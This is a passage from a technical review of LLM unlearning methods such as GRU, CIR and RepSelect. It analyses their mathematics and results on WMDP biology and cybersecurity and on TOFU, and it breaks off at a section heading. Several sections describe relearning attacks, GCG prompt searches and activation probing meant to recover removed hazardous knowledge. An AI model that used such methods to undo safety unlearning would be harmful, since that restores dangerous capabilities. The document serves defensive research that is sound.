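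Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRU depends on the quality of the retain data, and propose a variant, TRU, for when no retain data is available. For each forget example, TRU protects the other forget examples in place of retain data. When forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors on Llama-2-7B, TRU had a log forget quality of −4.9 and a utility of 0.47, compared with −8.7 and 0.29 for NPO. Forget examples share things worth keeping, such as grammar, but when the target is a whole field like virology, they also share much of what the model is supposed to lose.

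### Where the first-order guarantee fails

The optimiser can also break the guarantee, even when steps are short. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately after GRU has made its correction. Suppose the retain gradient is $(1,1)$ and the corrected gradient is $(1,-1)$, which is orthogonal to it. If AdamW divides the two entries by 1 and 10, the step points along $(1,-0.1)$. Its inner product with the retain gradient is 0.9, so the retain loss changes to first order. FALCON's optimiser, Sophia, also rescales each weight's gradient separately.

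GU is meant to correct for this. It divides both gradients by Adam's divisors, projects, multiplies the result by the divisors and passes it to Adam, which divides by them again. The final step is therefore orthogonal to the rescaled retain gradient, $(1,0.1)$, but the change in retain loss depends on the original gradient, $(1,1)$. For example, a step along $(0.1,-1)$ is orthogonal to the rescaled gradient but has an inner product of −0.9 with the original. Using the square roots of Adam's divisors instead would make the final step orthogonal to the original gradient, apart from the effect of Adam's momentum, which mixes in earlier gradients.

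Errors also accumulate over a run. In the two-weight example, ten projected steps of 0.01, with a fresh retain gradient each time, raise the retain loss by less than 0.008, compared with 0.08 for one step of 0.1. Smaller steps therefore reduce the drift but don't remove it, and a language model's loss can curve far more sharply than a circle. This drift probably contributed to the collapse of MMLU scores within 20 steps of GRU, along with the limited retain data.

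A constraint based on a layer's inputs avoids the approximation, as in Ju and colleagues' null-space method. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects unlearning gradients into the null space of the inputs that a layer receives on retain text, which keeps the layer's outputs for those inputs the same. It relaxes this condition to keep enough of the forget gradient, which makes the method approximate again, and reports utility losses of 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP. Working with a layer's inputs also fits the evidence that filtering activations is more selective than masking individual weights.

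### Protection for the retain set and relearning

Neither the GRU paper nor the GU paper includes a relearning test. Hu and colleagues attacked FALCON with GCG, which searches for a prompt prefix that brings out the forgotten answers. After up to 2,000 rounds, Yi-6B-Chat's biology accuracy was at most 28.9%, compared with 27.7% without the attack and 65.4% before unlearning. They also tried to read the answers from intermediate activations, with little success. They conclude that FALCON's removal of knowledge is "more permanent", but neither test changes the weights, as a relearning attack would.

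There is no algebraic reason to expect projection to make relearning harder. When gradient ascent on the forget loss conflicts with the retain objective, the gradients of the two losses have a positive inner product, so ordinary training on the retain text also lowers the forget loss. Projection changes the unlearning step but doesn't remove this overlap, so fine-tuning on related text can still push the model back towards what it knew.

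Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that GU "fully removes the parametric memory" of invented facts, and support it with sample answers. In one, the model should forget that an author's first book was *Manual of Mineralogy*. After GU, the model names a different book, but it also did so before unlearning, so this answer isn't evidence that GU removed anything.

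## Removing common directions before the update: CIR

GRU, GU and FALCON use retain text to identify what an update should leave alone. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which Sondej and Yang published in September 2025, uses the forget set itself. It assumes that whatever many forget texts have in common is general knowledge or grammar. It removes those shared directions from every activation and output gradient, then computes the weight update from what remains. Unlike DOGE and LUNAR, CIR doesn't need a direction that characterises the forget set.

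### From masking weights to removing directions

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, restricts updates one weight at a time. It lets unlearning change a weight only when the unlearning gradient and the retaining gradient have the same sign. The experiment with capital cities, which used the fact about Rome to choose what to mask, tests whether single weights are the right unit to mask. Comparing each masked update with the unmasked one shows how much the mask helps.

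| Update to one weight matrix | Harm to the Madrid fact, as a share of the wanted effect |
|---|---|
| No mask | 58% |
| Mask on single weights | 33% |
| Mask on whole rows and columns | 5% |

Masking single weights therefore removes less than half of the relative harm. Masking rows and columns removes nearly all of it, but the ratio doesn't measure how much of the wanted effect survives. A mask that deleted almost the entire update could also have a ratio of 5%, and Sondej and Yang don't report how much each mask deleted. The Rome sentence is also an unusually good control for the Madrid sentence, because the two share a template. Someone unlearning virology wouldn't have such a closely matched control.

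CIR goes further by removing directions instead of rows and columns. The evidence for this step comes from the WMDP runs. The experiment with capitals doesn't test it.

### The algorithm

CIR treats each trained MLP matrix separately and works in passes over the forget set.

1. Run the model on forget text, backpropagate the unlearning loss, and store the activation $a$ and output gradient $g$ that reach the matrix for each token.
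2. At the end of the pass, compute the mean and the principal components of the stored activations. Do the same for the gradients, then empty the store.
3. On the next pass, remove the mean direction $m$ (scaled to unit length) from each new activation, and then the top $k$ components $v_i$:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i .$$

4. Clean each output gradient in the same way, using its own mean and components.
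5. Multiply and update: $\Delta W = -\eta\sum_t g_{\text{pure},t}\,a_{\text{pure},t}^{\top}$. A training step on retain text can follow.

The first pass makes no updates because it has no components to remove yet. Each later pass uses the components from the pass before. The components drift as the weights change, so Sondej and Yang recompute them after every pass, though they say recomputing less often would also work.

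CIR usually removes 24 activation directions and 36 gradient directions. In the hyperparameter tests, removing one direction means removing only the mean, so these counts probably include the mean. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so CIR removes less than 1% of the dimensions from residual-stream vectors.

Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first is 3 on every token, the second is 2 or −2 depending on the subtopic, and the third is 1 on tokens that express one particular fact and 0 elsewhere. A token for that fact has the activation $(3,2,1)$. Removing the mean leaves about $(0,2,1)$, and then removing the first principal component leaves about $(0,0,1)$. A token for another fact from the same subtopic has the activation $(3,2,0)$. An update formed from the full activation of the target fact acts on that fact with strength 14 and on the other fact with strength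 13, while an update formed from the cleaned activation acts on them with strengths 1 and 0.

The order of the two removals matters slightly. Principal components describe variation around the mean and needn't be orthogonal to the mean, so removing them second can put back a little of the mean direction. Removing both together as one subspace would avoid this.

### Cleaning only one side does little

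Sondej and Yang varied the number of directions removed on each side. For these runs they used Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP cybersecurity questions and the loss from Circuit Breakers, an existing method. They allowed the loss on general text to rise by 0.5% and did no retain training. The scores are percent accuracy after a relearning test, where chance is 25%. The columns give the number of activation directions removed.

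| Gradient directions removed | 0 | 1 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 51 | 53 | 52 | 48 |
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 46 | 43 | 43 |
| 12 | 56 | 57 | 41 | 40 | 38 |
| 36 | 56 | 57 | 38 | 37 | 37 |

Removing 24 activation directions alone lowers accuracy by two points, and removing 36 gradient directions alone doesn't lower it, but removing both lowers it by 17 points. Removing only the mean activation and the mean gradient has no effect. The exact number of directions hardly matters between 12 and 48 of each kind.

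The activation and gradient overlaps multiply, which may explain part of this. If each filter triples the forgetting possible within the disruption limit, a one-point drop becomes three points with one filter and nine with both. But this doesn't explain why the gradient filter didn't help even a little on its own.

### When a common direction is the one to forget

Frequency can serve as a proxy for irrelevance when the forget set covers many separate facts. Sondej and Yang wrote three sentences for each test question. The final biology comparison has 112 questions, so any one fact appears in three of 336 sentences, while grammar and broad concepts such as "virus" appear in far more. Computing the components on the forget set also worked better than computing them on other text, and it adds little computation because unlearning already needs the same forward and backward passes.

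Sondej and Yang acknowledge that the assumption fails for tendencies such as deceptiveness. If every forget example is deceptive, deception is one of the most common representations in the set, so CIR would protect it.

A narrow forget set should cause the same problem. In TOFU's two-author task, for example, the features that distinguish the two authors would vary across the whole set and probably be among the top components. CIR could still target the details of single answers, but it would leave the model's response to the authors' identities largely intact.

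Principal component analysis also ranks directions by variance rather than frequency. A feature that appears with strength $s$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens has variance $p(1-p)s^2$, so a feature with strength 1 on half of the tokens has variance 0.25, while one with strength 10 on 1% of tokens has variance 0.99. A rare but strong feature can therefore outrank a common one, and CIR would remove it even if it belonged to the fact.

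The opposite error is also possible, because a harmless detail that occurs in one sentence looks just as specific as a dangerous one. Sondej and Yang found that the wording of the forget text matters a lot for this reason. In an earlier corpus, Deeb and Roger followed the facts with remarks about careful oversight. Sondej and Yang instead asked GPT-4.1 for short sentences without such padding, and report that this greatly reduced disruption. They generated 20 sentences per question but used only three, because using more made unlearning worse.

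### The loss on MLP outputs

CIR works with any unlearning loss. In their main experiments, Sondej and Yang started from Circuit Breakers rather than gradient ascent. Zou, Phan and colleagues designed Circuit Breakers to interrupt a model while it gives a harmful answer, and described it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Its loss is the cosine similarity between the current and original residual stream on harmful text, and training does not reduce it below zero.

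Sondej and Yang changed this loss in two ways. They replaced the cosine with a dot product, because a model can lower a cosine by adding a large unrelated vector. If the original vector is $(1,0)$ and the current one is $(1,10)$, the cosine is only 0.1 although the original content is still there, while the dot product is still 1. In their tests, the cosine loss did increase the size of the activations, and it disrupted the model more for the same amount of forgetting. (RMU relies on large added vectors.)

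They also applied the loss to what each MLP adds to the residual stream instead of to the stream itself. Let $o$ be an MLP's output for a token, $o_0$ its original output, and $n$ the average length of the original outputs at that layer. The loss is

$$L = \frac{\max(0,\; o\cdot o_0)}{n^2}.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to $o$ is $o_0/n^2$ until the dot product reaches zero, and zero after that. Training therefore pushes each output against its original direction only until that point, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing. The start-of-text token is left out because breaking its representation damages all text.

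The filter changes where training on this loss stops, which Sondej and Yang don't discuss. Suppose $o_0=(3,1)$ and the first coordinate is common. The filtered gradient can change only the second coordinate, so the dot product reaches zero only when that coordinate is −9. Training would flip the sign of the rare part and make it nine times as large, unless the disruption limit ended the run first.

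A comparison across layers separates the effect of the new loss from that of the projection. The scores are again cybersecurity accuracies after relearning, with a disruption limit of 0.5% and no retain training.

| Method | Layers 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers loss | 55.2 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
| Circuit Breakers loss with CIR | 51.0 | 43.7 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 51.4 |
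| MLP-output loss with CIR | 47.4 | 37.4 | 44.5 | 48.2 | 41.0 |

At layers 6–12, which Sondej and Yang chose for their final method, the projection lowers accuracy by 13.5 points and the new MLP-output loss lowers it by another 6.3. They report the gain from the new loss as 40%, but it is 47% based on the scores in the table (6.3/13.5). It would be 40% if the model scored about 59.5% before unlearning. In the three later layer ranges, the new loss lowers accuracy more than the projection does. No run used the new loss without CIR, so it is unclear whether the gain from this loss depends on the projection.

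The best loss on the model's final predictions pushed the correct token's logit down to zero. It was very good at stopping the model from producing the answer, but the model could still pick the answer from a list. Losses that broke internal representations prevented both.

### Forgetting before and after the first 0.1% of damage

Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times on Llama-3.1-8B with the cybersecurity questions. They varied the losses, the learning rates and the number of directions removed, and sometimes left out retain training. For each run, they recorded the accuracy when the retain loss reached 100.1% of its starting value. They then continued unlearning and finally ran a relearning test until accuracy stopped rising.

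Relearning restored accuracy at most to its level when the retain loss crossed the threshold. If accuracy had fallen from 57% to 45% by then, and to 35% by the end of unlearning, fine-tuning could bring it back to about 45% but not to 57%. Relearning reversed most of the later forgetting, though some of it survived in some runs.

Their explanation is that disruptive unlearning breaks representations that also occur in the attacker's text. Fine-tuning on other biology facts repairs the model's general concepts of biology, which restores any fact that had become unreachable only because those concepts were broken. A representation specific to one fact doesn't appear in the attacker's text, so fine-tuning doesn't repair it. This would also explain why Deeb and Roger, who let the retain loss rise by 5%, found almost no lasting forgetting.

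But in the 50 runs, the forgetting that lasted was both less disruptive and earlier, so the runs can't show which of the two made it last. Using the successor method RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues later found that longer runs cause more forgetting before relearning but leave less after it, which fits either explanation. A better test would compare early updates that are disruptive with late ones that aren't.

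The threshold is also very small. The model's loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, starts at about 2.85, so a rise of 0.1% is only about 0.003. Sondej and colleagues later stopped using the loss to measure disruption, partly because it was noisier than measuring how far the model's predictions had moved. Retain training can also hold the retain loss down.

All 50 runs used some form of CIR, so they don't show that gradient ascent alone causes permanent forgetting if stopped early enough. The two baselines in the main comparison had hardly forgotten anything by that point.

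### Results on WMDP

For the main comparison, Sondej and Yang removed WMDP questions with long answers and those that Llama-3.1-8B answered worse than chance. This left 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions. They set aside a fifth for development and used 112 and 165 in the final runs. The forget sentences paraphrase the facts in these questions, unlike in Li and colleagues' set-up. The scores therefore measure how well CIR removes the facts in the forget text, not whether it removes the rest of a field. Covering a field would take orders of magnitude more facts, and Sondej and Yang name the lack of high-quality forget text as the main obstacle.

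The baselines were Circuit Breakers and gradient difference. When the WikiText loss was allowed to rise by only 0.1%, neither lowered accuracy by more than one point, even before relearning. Sondej and Yang therefore raised the limit to 3% for both baselines and tuned them again. The times below include evaluation.

| Method | Allowed rise in WikiText loss | Unlearning time, biology | Unlearning time, cybersecurity |
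|---|---|---|---|
| CIR | 0.1% | 5 min (16 passes) | 5 min (10 passes) |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 16 min (95 passes) | 45 min (161 passes) |
| Gradient difference | 3% | 106 min (409 passes) | 14 min (31 passes) |

They then ran the relearning test for 100 passes and recorded the peak of the smoothed accuracy curve on the held-out fifth of the facts. CIR did far better than both baselines on both subjects. The paper shows the main accuracies only as curves, but it gives numbers for CIR without retain training: 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, both still well above chance. Full CIR did better than this. The Circuit Breakers loss without the projection or retain training ended at 57.2% on cybersecurity, even with a looser limit of 0.5%.

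Loosening CIR's limit to 1% on cybersecurity helped little, because the extra forgetting mostly disappeared on relearning. With Circuit Breakers, accuracy on the same questions suddenly went back up partway through unlearning, apparently because the retain loss had begun to undo the forgetting. Relearning from the point of lowest accuracy gave an even less robust result.

Some of the accuracy regained on cybersecurity questions may reflect guessing. For example, one question is about what a testing tool's `-max_len` flag does, and the right answer, that it sets the maximum length of an input, could be guessed from the flag's name. The correct option was also the longest one in 52% of the 21 questions on which relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven.

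Gradient difference has no projection, but it also uses a different loss from CIR, so its failure doesn't show how much the projection adds to gradient ascent. The layer comparison is better evidence that the projection helps, but it uses the Circuit Breakers loss.

### Why the headline multiples differ

The preprint's abstract claims that CIR lowers post-relearning accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract gives 30 and 6 times for the same comparison. Both abstracts use the same model and baseline and claim 30 times less disruption, and neither explains why the accuracy figures changed.

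Each multiple is CIR's drop in accuracy divided by Circuit Breakers' drop, which was close to zero. Even a fall from 100% to chance is only 75 points, so a multiple of 80 means that Circuit Breakers lowered biology accuracy by less than one point. If CIR lowered it by 30 points, Circuit Breakers' drop would be 0.4 points at a multiple of 80 and 1.0 at a multiple of 30. If CIR lowered cybersecurity accuracy by 20 points, Circuit Breakers' drop would be 0.7 points in one version and 3.3 in the other.

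Such differences are smaller than the effect of a single question. A fifth of 112 biology questions is about 22, so each is worth 4.5 points. The paper's analysis of guessable questions covers 28 cybersecurity questions, worth 3.6 points each. Retuning the baseline or smoothing its curve differently could therefore change the headline figure several-fold in either direction without any change in CIR, and the multiple would have been infinite if Circuit Breakers had recovered completely.

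The multiples also combine the effects of the projection and the new loss, and they compare runs with different disruption limits. The looser limit should favour the baselines, although according to Sondej and Yang, forgetting that comes with so much damage rarely lasts. The paper's best figure for the projection alone, with the same loss and limit on both sides, is the drop from 57.2% to 43.7% on cybersecurity. This drop is large, but it comes from one model and one subject.

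## Confining the update to low-variance directions: RepSelect

RepSelect, which Sondej and colleagues released in June 2026, is the successor to CIR. Like CIR, it filters both the activations and the output gradients, but it returns to gradient ascent for the loss, takes one step instead of many, and damps common directions instead of deleting them. Because the loss is ordinary gradient ascent, switching the filter off directly tests what a directional constraint adds.

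### The procedure

1. Train a removable LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass.
2. With the adapter active, run the model over the forget set and add up the gradient of the forget loss for each MLP matrix, without changing the matrix. Then discard the adapter.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of each summed gradient.
4. Damp its 512 largest components, on the input side and on the output side.
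5. Add the damped gradient to the original weights in a single step of strength $\alpha$.

A model may not show the unwanted behaviour on forget text, in which case the gradient would target harmless representations. Training the adapter briefly on that text brings the behaviour out. In the ablations, removing the adapter made no difference for biology facts, which the models recall without prompting, but it consistently weakened unlearning for answers that encourage animal abuse, which the models mostly suppress.

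Taking one step also avoids the runaway loss of gradient ascent, because all the gradients come from the weights before unlearning. Repeating the procedure over several passes was unstable with the gradient ascent loss. Using the NPO loss made the repeated passes stable but gave no better results than the single step.

Sondej and colleagues claim a speed-up of 20 to 100 times, from 3–9 hours for a baseline to 5–15 minutes for RepSelect. The baseline's time covers a search over 30 settings, which is 6 to 18 minutes per setting. A single run of RepSelect therefore takes about as long as a baseline run, and RepSelect is faster overall because it needs little tuning.

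### How damping changes the gradient

The singular value decomposition writes the summed gradient as

$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, w_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots,$$

where the $v_i$ are orthogonal directions in the layer's input, the $w_i$ are orthogonal directions in its output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the size of each component. For an activation $a$, the damping formula is

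$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i ,$$

with $k=512$. It multiplies the part of $a$ along $v_i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, so the strongest direction shrinks most and the weakest of the 512 stays as it is. In the algorithm, the $\lambda_i$ are the singular values of $G$. As with CIR's filter, one can apply the formula to the finished gradient instead of to each activation.

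Damping the input side turns each of the top 512 coefficients from $\sigma_i$ into $\sigma_k$. Damping the output side multiplies by $\sigma_k/\sigma_i$ again, so the final update is

$$G' = \sum_{i\le k} \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_i}\, w_i v_i^{\top} + \sum_{i>k}\sigma_i\, w_i v_i^{\top}.$$

This reverses the order of the top components, and the largest one ends up with the smallest coefficient. To first order, the step still raises the forget loss, by $\alpha$ times the inner product of $G$ and $G'$. Each of the top 512 components contributes $\sigma_k^2$ to that product, whatever its original size. For example, with $\sigma_{512}=1$:

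| Singular value | After damping the input side | After damping both sides | Contribution to the rise in forget loss, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 → 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 → 1 |
| 1 (the 512th) | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 0.5 (outside the top 512) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 → 0.25 |

The damped gradient is therefore a much weaker unlearning step at the same $\alpha$, and RepSelect has to compensate with a larger one.

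### Why divide by retain-set variances

By default, RepSelect uses only the forget set, but Sondej and colleagues also tested a variant that takes its components from retain text. The argument for dividing by retain-set variances follows from the aim of raising the forget loss as much as possible for a fixed amount of damage to retained behaviour.

To first order, an update $\Delta W$ raises the forget loss by the inner product $\langle G, \Delta W\rangle$. The cost is the change in the model's predictions on retain text, measured by the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. This divergence is zero when nothing changes and can't be negative, so for small updates it grows with the square of the step:

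$$\text{cost} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[(g^{\top}\Delta W a)^2\big].$$

Here $a$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the output gradient for a next token drawn from the model's own predictions. Suppose that $a$ and $g$ vary independently. Let $v_i$ now be the principal directions of the retain inputs, with variances $\alpha_i$, and $w_j$ those of the output gradients, with variances $\beta_j$ (both measured from zero, so that they include the mean). If the update has the coefficient $c_{ij}$ on $w_j v_i^{\top}$ and the forget gradient has $G_{ij}$, the problem is to

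$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}c_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\beta_j c_{ij}^2 = \epsilon .$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero, with multiplier $\mu$, gives

$$c_{ij} = \frac{G_{ij}}{\mu\,\alpha_i\beta_j}.$$

The best update divides the forget gradient by the retain variance on both sides. The forget-set algorithm only approximates this rule, because it uses different text and because the singular values of a summed gradient are not variances.

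Suppose the forget gradient has a component of 10 along one direction with retain variance 100, and components of 1 along a hundred directions with retain variance 1. Gradient ascent uses these components unchanged, for a gain of 200 and a retain penalty of 5,050. Dividing them by the variances gives a gain of 101 and a penalty of 50.5. Shrinking the gradient ascent step to the same penalty reduces its gain to 20. The divided update therefore achieves about five times as much forgetting for the same penalty, almost all of it from the hundred low-variance directions.

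An analysis of CIR in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* arrives at the same product $\alpha_i\beta_j$ from the attacker's side, with the variances taken from the attacker's text. The product approximates the curvature of the relearning loss. After $T$ steps of relearning with learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of the unlearning change that remains is

$$(1-\eta\,\alpha_i\beta_j)^T \approx e^{-\eta\,\alpha_i\beta_j T}.$$

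If relearning undoes 90% of the change along one component, it undoes only about 2.3% along a component with a hundredth of the curvature. The derivation assumes that the attacker's loss is quadratic and that the original weights are its minimum. These assumptions are hard to defend for a long attack, but the derivation explains how one filter could both reduce disruption and make forgetting last.

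Retain text may not always be the best source for the variances, because durability depends on the attacker's text, which resembles the forget set. In their preprint's ablations, Sondej and colleagues found that components from the forget set worked better for biology facts, while for animal abuse the better source varied with the model.

### Where the updates go

To find out why other methods fail, Sondej and colleagues computed the principal components of the MLP inputs on biology forget text and measured how much of each method's weight update falls along the top 50. The shares below are fractions of the update's squared norm within the components they analysed, about 400 per layer.

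| Model | Baselines and ordinary fine-tuning | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10 | 33–41% | about 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10 | 50–62% | about 4% |

An update spread evenly over 400 components would put 12.5% in the top 50. The baselines put more than that in the top 50, while RepSelect puts less. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, RepSelect's share was 11–12% in the comparison with the baselines, which is close to an even spread.

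The fine-tuned model in this comparison, which stands in for an attacker, was trained on forget data for 50 steps. Its share on Llama-3.1-8B was 34%, within the baselines' range. Sondej and colleagues conclude that relearning undoes ordinary unlearning because both work in the same directions. In their appendix, they prove an exact version of this for an attack whose update is proportional to the original forget gradient. The fraction of such an attack that can interfere with RepSelect is the share of the gradient's squared singular values outside the top $k$.

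They don't give the size of that share for $k=512$, but the activations suggest that it isn't small. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 400 components hold 65% of the forget variance, and the next 112 can add at most about 6%. If the gradient's spectrum is similar, nearly 30% of the attack would still fall in the directions RepSelect uses. A real attacker also starts from the unlearned model, whose gradients may point towards what unlearning damaged. So the proposition makes robustness plausible, but the evidence for robustness comes from the relearning results.

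The diagnosis uses components taken from activations, while RepSelect takes its components from the weight gradient. The top-50 subspaces of the two sets overlap by 65%, and the attacker's share is about the same in both, so the diagnosis probably applies to RepSelect's components too.

### Whether the top components are shared

Sondej and colleagues describe the top components as shared with retain text and the lower ones as specific to the forget set. Their measurements for layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B only partly support this. The last row and last column of the table are calculated from their figures.

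| Components | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Forget-to-retain ratio | Retain variance per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 | 0.45% |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 | 0.18% |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 | 0.09% |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 | 0.05% |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 | 0.04% |
| All others | 35.1% | 72.2% | 0.5 | 0.02% |

The forget-to-retain ratio is highest in the top ten components and falls steadily from there. If "specific to the forget set" means that forget text varies along a direction much more than retain text does, the top components are the most specific of all. (The table also rules out the paper's statement that the top 50 components account for 36% of retain variance. The most it allows is 14%.)

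A separate measurement on three other models is consistent with this. Forget sentences had projections 1.06 to 2.2 times as large as those of retain sentences on the ten highest-variance components, while retain sentences had larger projections on the ten lowest. Sondej and colleagues also write that RepSelect suppresses directions that "broadly distinguish forget from retain data", which fits poorly with calling those directions shared.

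Interpreting the components also gives mixed evidence. In Llama-3.2-3B, some top components correspond to words common in ordinary biology text, such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", or just "the" and "in". One low-variance component responds most to a sentence about a genetic system for one strain of rotavirus. But in a middle layer, the sentences with the largest projections on the first component are about anthrax as a weapon and biological terror attacks, which a biology retain set would rarely mention.

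The last column of the table gives a better argument for damping. A component in the top ten carries about 12 times as much retain variance as one in the range 301–400, so the same weight change affects retained text far more when made along a top-ten component, even though it affects forget text more still. The derivation above depends on this absolute variance.

The derivation also shows that, at the best step size, the forgetting available from a direction for a fixed amount of damage to retained performance is proportional to $G_i^2/\alpha_i$. If the forget gradient's squared size is proportional to the forget variance, this quantity is proportional to the forget-to-retain ratio. By this measure, a single top-ten component offers three times as much forgetting as one from 301–400, but components 101–300 together offer about eight times as much as the top ten combined.

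So the top components are useful directions that gradient ascent overuses. On the same assumption, an update proportional to the forget gradient would put about 50% of its squared norm in the top 50 of the 400 components, and an update divided by retain variance would put about 7% there. RepSelect's measured share is 6%, close to that 7%.

### Results at equal disruption

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to forget. They ran every method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with five datasets. In each run, they limited the KL divergence on Wikipedia text to 0.01, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.4% in the loss. They tuned the baselines for robustness just as they tuned RepSelect, choosing the settings that gave the lowest answer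 probability after relearning.

In all 15 combinations, RepSelect lowered answer probability after relearning 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline did. Sondej and colleagues report a range of 4 to 50 in their ICML 2026 abstract, which covers an earlier set of experiments with four models and two datasets.

As with CIR, the factors come from dividing by a drop that is often close to zero, so the absolute values are more informative. The figures below give the average probability per token of the correct answer, in percent, for biology questions on Llama-3.1-8B.

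| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Relearning on related facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on general biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

After relearning, RepSelect is 13.0 points below the original model and NPO is 2.0 points below it, so RepSelect's drop is 6.5 times as large. The probability is per token, so the effect multiplies over a whole answer. For a five-token answer with these average probabilities, RepSelect would make the correct answer about 1,700 times less likely than in the original model, and NPO would make it a little under 2 times less likely.

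The gap is narrower when the model writes its own answer. After relearning, single-word overlap with the correct answer was 28.3% for the original model, 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect, so RepSelect's drop was 3.7 times NPO's. On continuations of retain text, every method scored within 0.6 points of the original model.

The result doesn't depend on the limit of 0.01. Sondej and colleagues varied the limit from 0.003 to 0.3 on the same task. RepSelect's answer probability after relearning was 7.7% at the strictest limit and 0.5% at the loosest, while every baseline stayed above 11.0% at every limit. Even at the strictest limit, RepSelect therefore forgot more durably than any baseline did at any limit.

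However, equal KL divergence doesn't guarantee equal damage. At the loosest limit, RepSelect's MMLU score fell from 71.3% to 49.4%, while the baselines stayed between 68% and 72%. Up to a limit of 0.03, the scores were comparable, and RepSelect scored between 68.7% and 70.4%. In the main biology runs, RepSelect lowered MMLU by at most 0.2 points on each of the three models.

Sondej and colleagues also tried to recover knowledge by putting solved examples in the prompt. With five examples, the biology score on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.517 for the original model, 0.148 for SimNPO, the best baseline, and 0.001 for RepSelect. They call the score accuracy, but the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B gets only 0.102 without examples, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The score probably isn't based on comparing the four options with each other, so a model could get close to zero by no longer answering in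 the expected form.

In the same experiment, gradient difference reduced Llama's probability of harmful answers about animals from 0.156 to 0.000, but only to 0.154 under the main settings. RepSelect reduced it to 0.000 and 0.128, respectively. Such large differences suggest that this experiment did not enforce the usual limit on disruption, so the main comparison is more reliable.

### Gradient ascent with and without the filter

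The main comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the baselines also use other losses and optimisers and take many steps. Sondej and colleagues isolated it in an ablation. They computed the same summed gradient with and without damping, left out the adapter, and searched for the strength that just met the disruption limit.

Without damping, the update is a single large step of gradient ascent, and it failed to unlearn within the limit. Damping only the activations or only the output gradients helped less than damping both. According to the formula, damping one side makes the top 512 components equal, while damping both gives the largest components the smallest weights.

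This comparison is the clearest evidence so far that a directional constraint improves gradient ascent, since both versions use the same loss, data and number of steps, and each has its own update strength. It leaves open whether unfiltered ascent could do better with many small steps, because the gradient would change direction along the way. In the main comparison, the baselines that took many steps with a retain loss still produced little lasting forgetting.

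### Weaker results on harmful tendencies

The whole forget set encourages animal abuse, so filtering common directions out of the update should partly protect this tendency from unlearning, and RepSelect does have less effect on it. The answer probabilities in the table come from the appendix to the main experiments and were measured before any relearning.

| Model and target | Original model | RepSelect | Reduction |
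|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.160 | 0.017 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.156 | 0.128 | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 0.067 | 0.023 | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.090 | 30% |

Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions in each token's probability compound over a long answer. Lowering each token's probability by 10% makes a given 50-token answer more than 99% less likely. That is correct for one exact wording, but the model may still give the same harmful answer in different words.

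Baselines sometimes reduce the probability of harmful answers more than RepSelect does. On Qwen, RMU reduced it to 0.034, compared with 0.090 for RepSelect. RMU's probability was still lower, at 0.048 against 0.102, after an attacker fine-tuned the model with a copy of RepSelect's damping. On Llama, NPO did slightly better than RepSelect in the same test, at 0.133 against 0.138. This attack was weaker than ordinary relearning in every case, and after ordinary relearning RepSelect had the lowest probability. RMU may strongly suppress the behaviour without fully removing it, so that only a stronger attack reveals it. Still, a developer who worries mainly about ordinary use or weak attacks would have reason to prefer RMU for this behaviour on Qwen.

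RepSelect needs very little text to change a tendency. On animal abuse, 10 forget examples gave more than half of the largest effect, and the effect stopped growing beyond 90. Each fact, by contrast, needs its own sentences in the forget set.

### The conflict with DOGE

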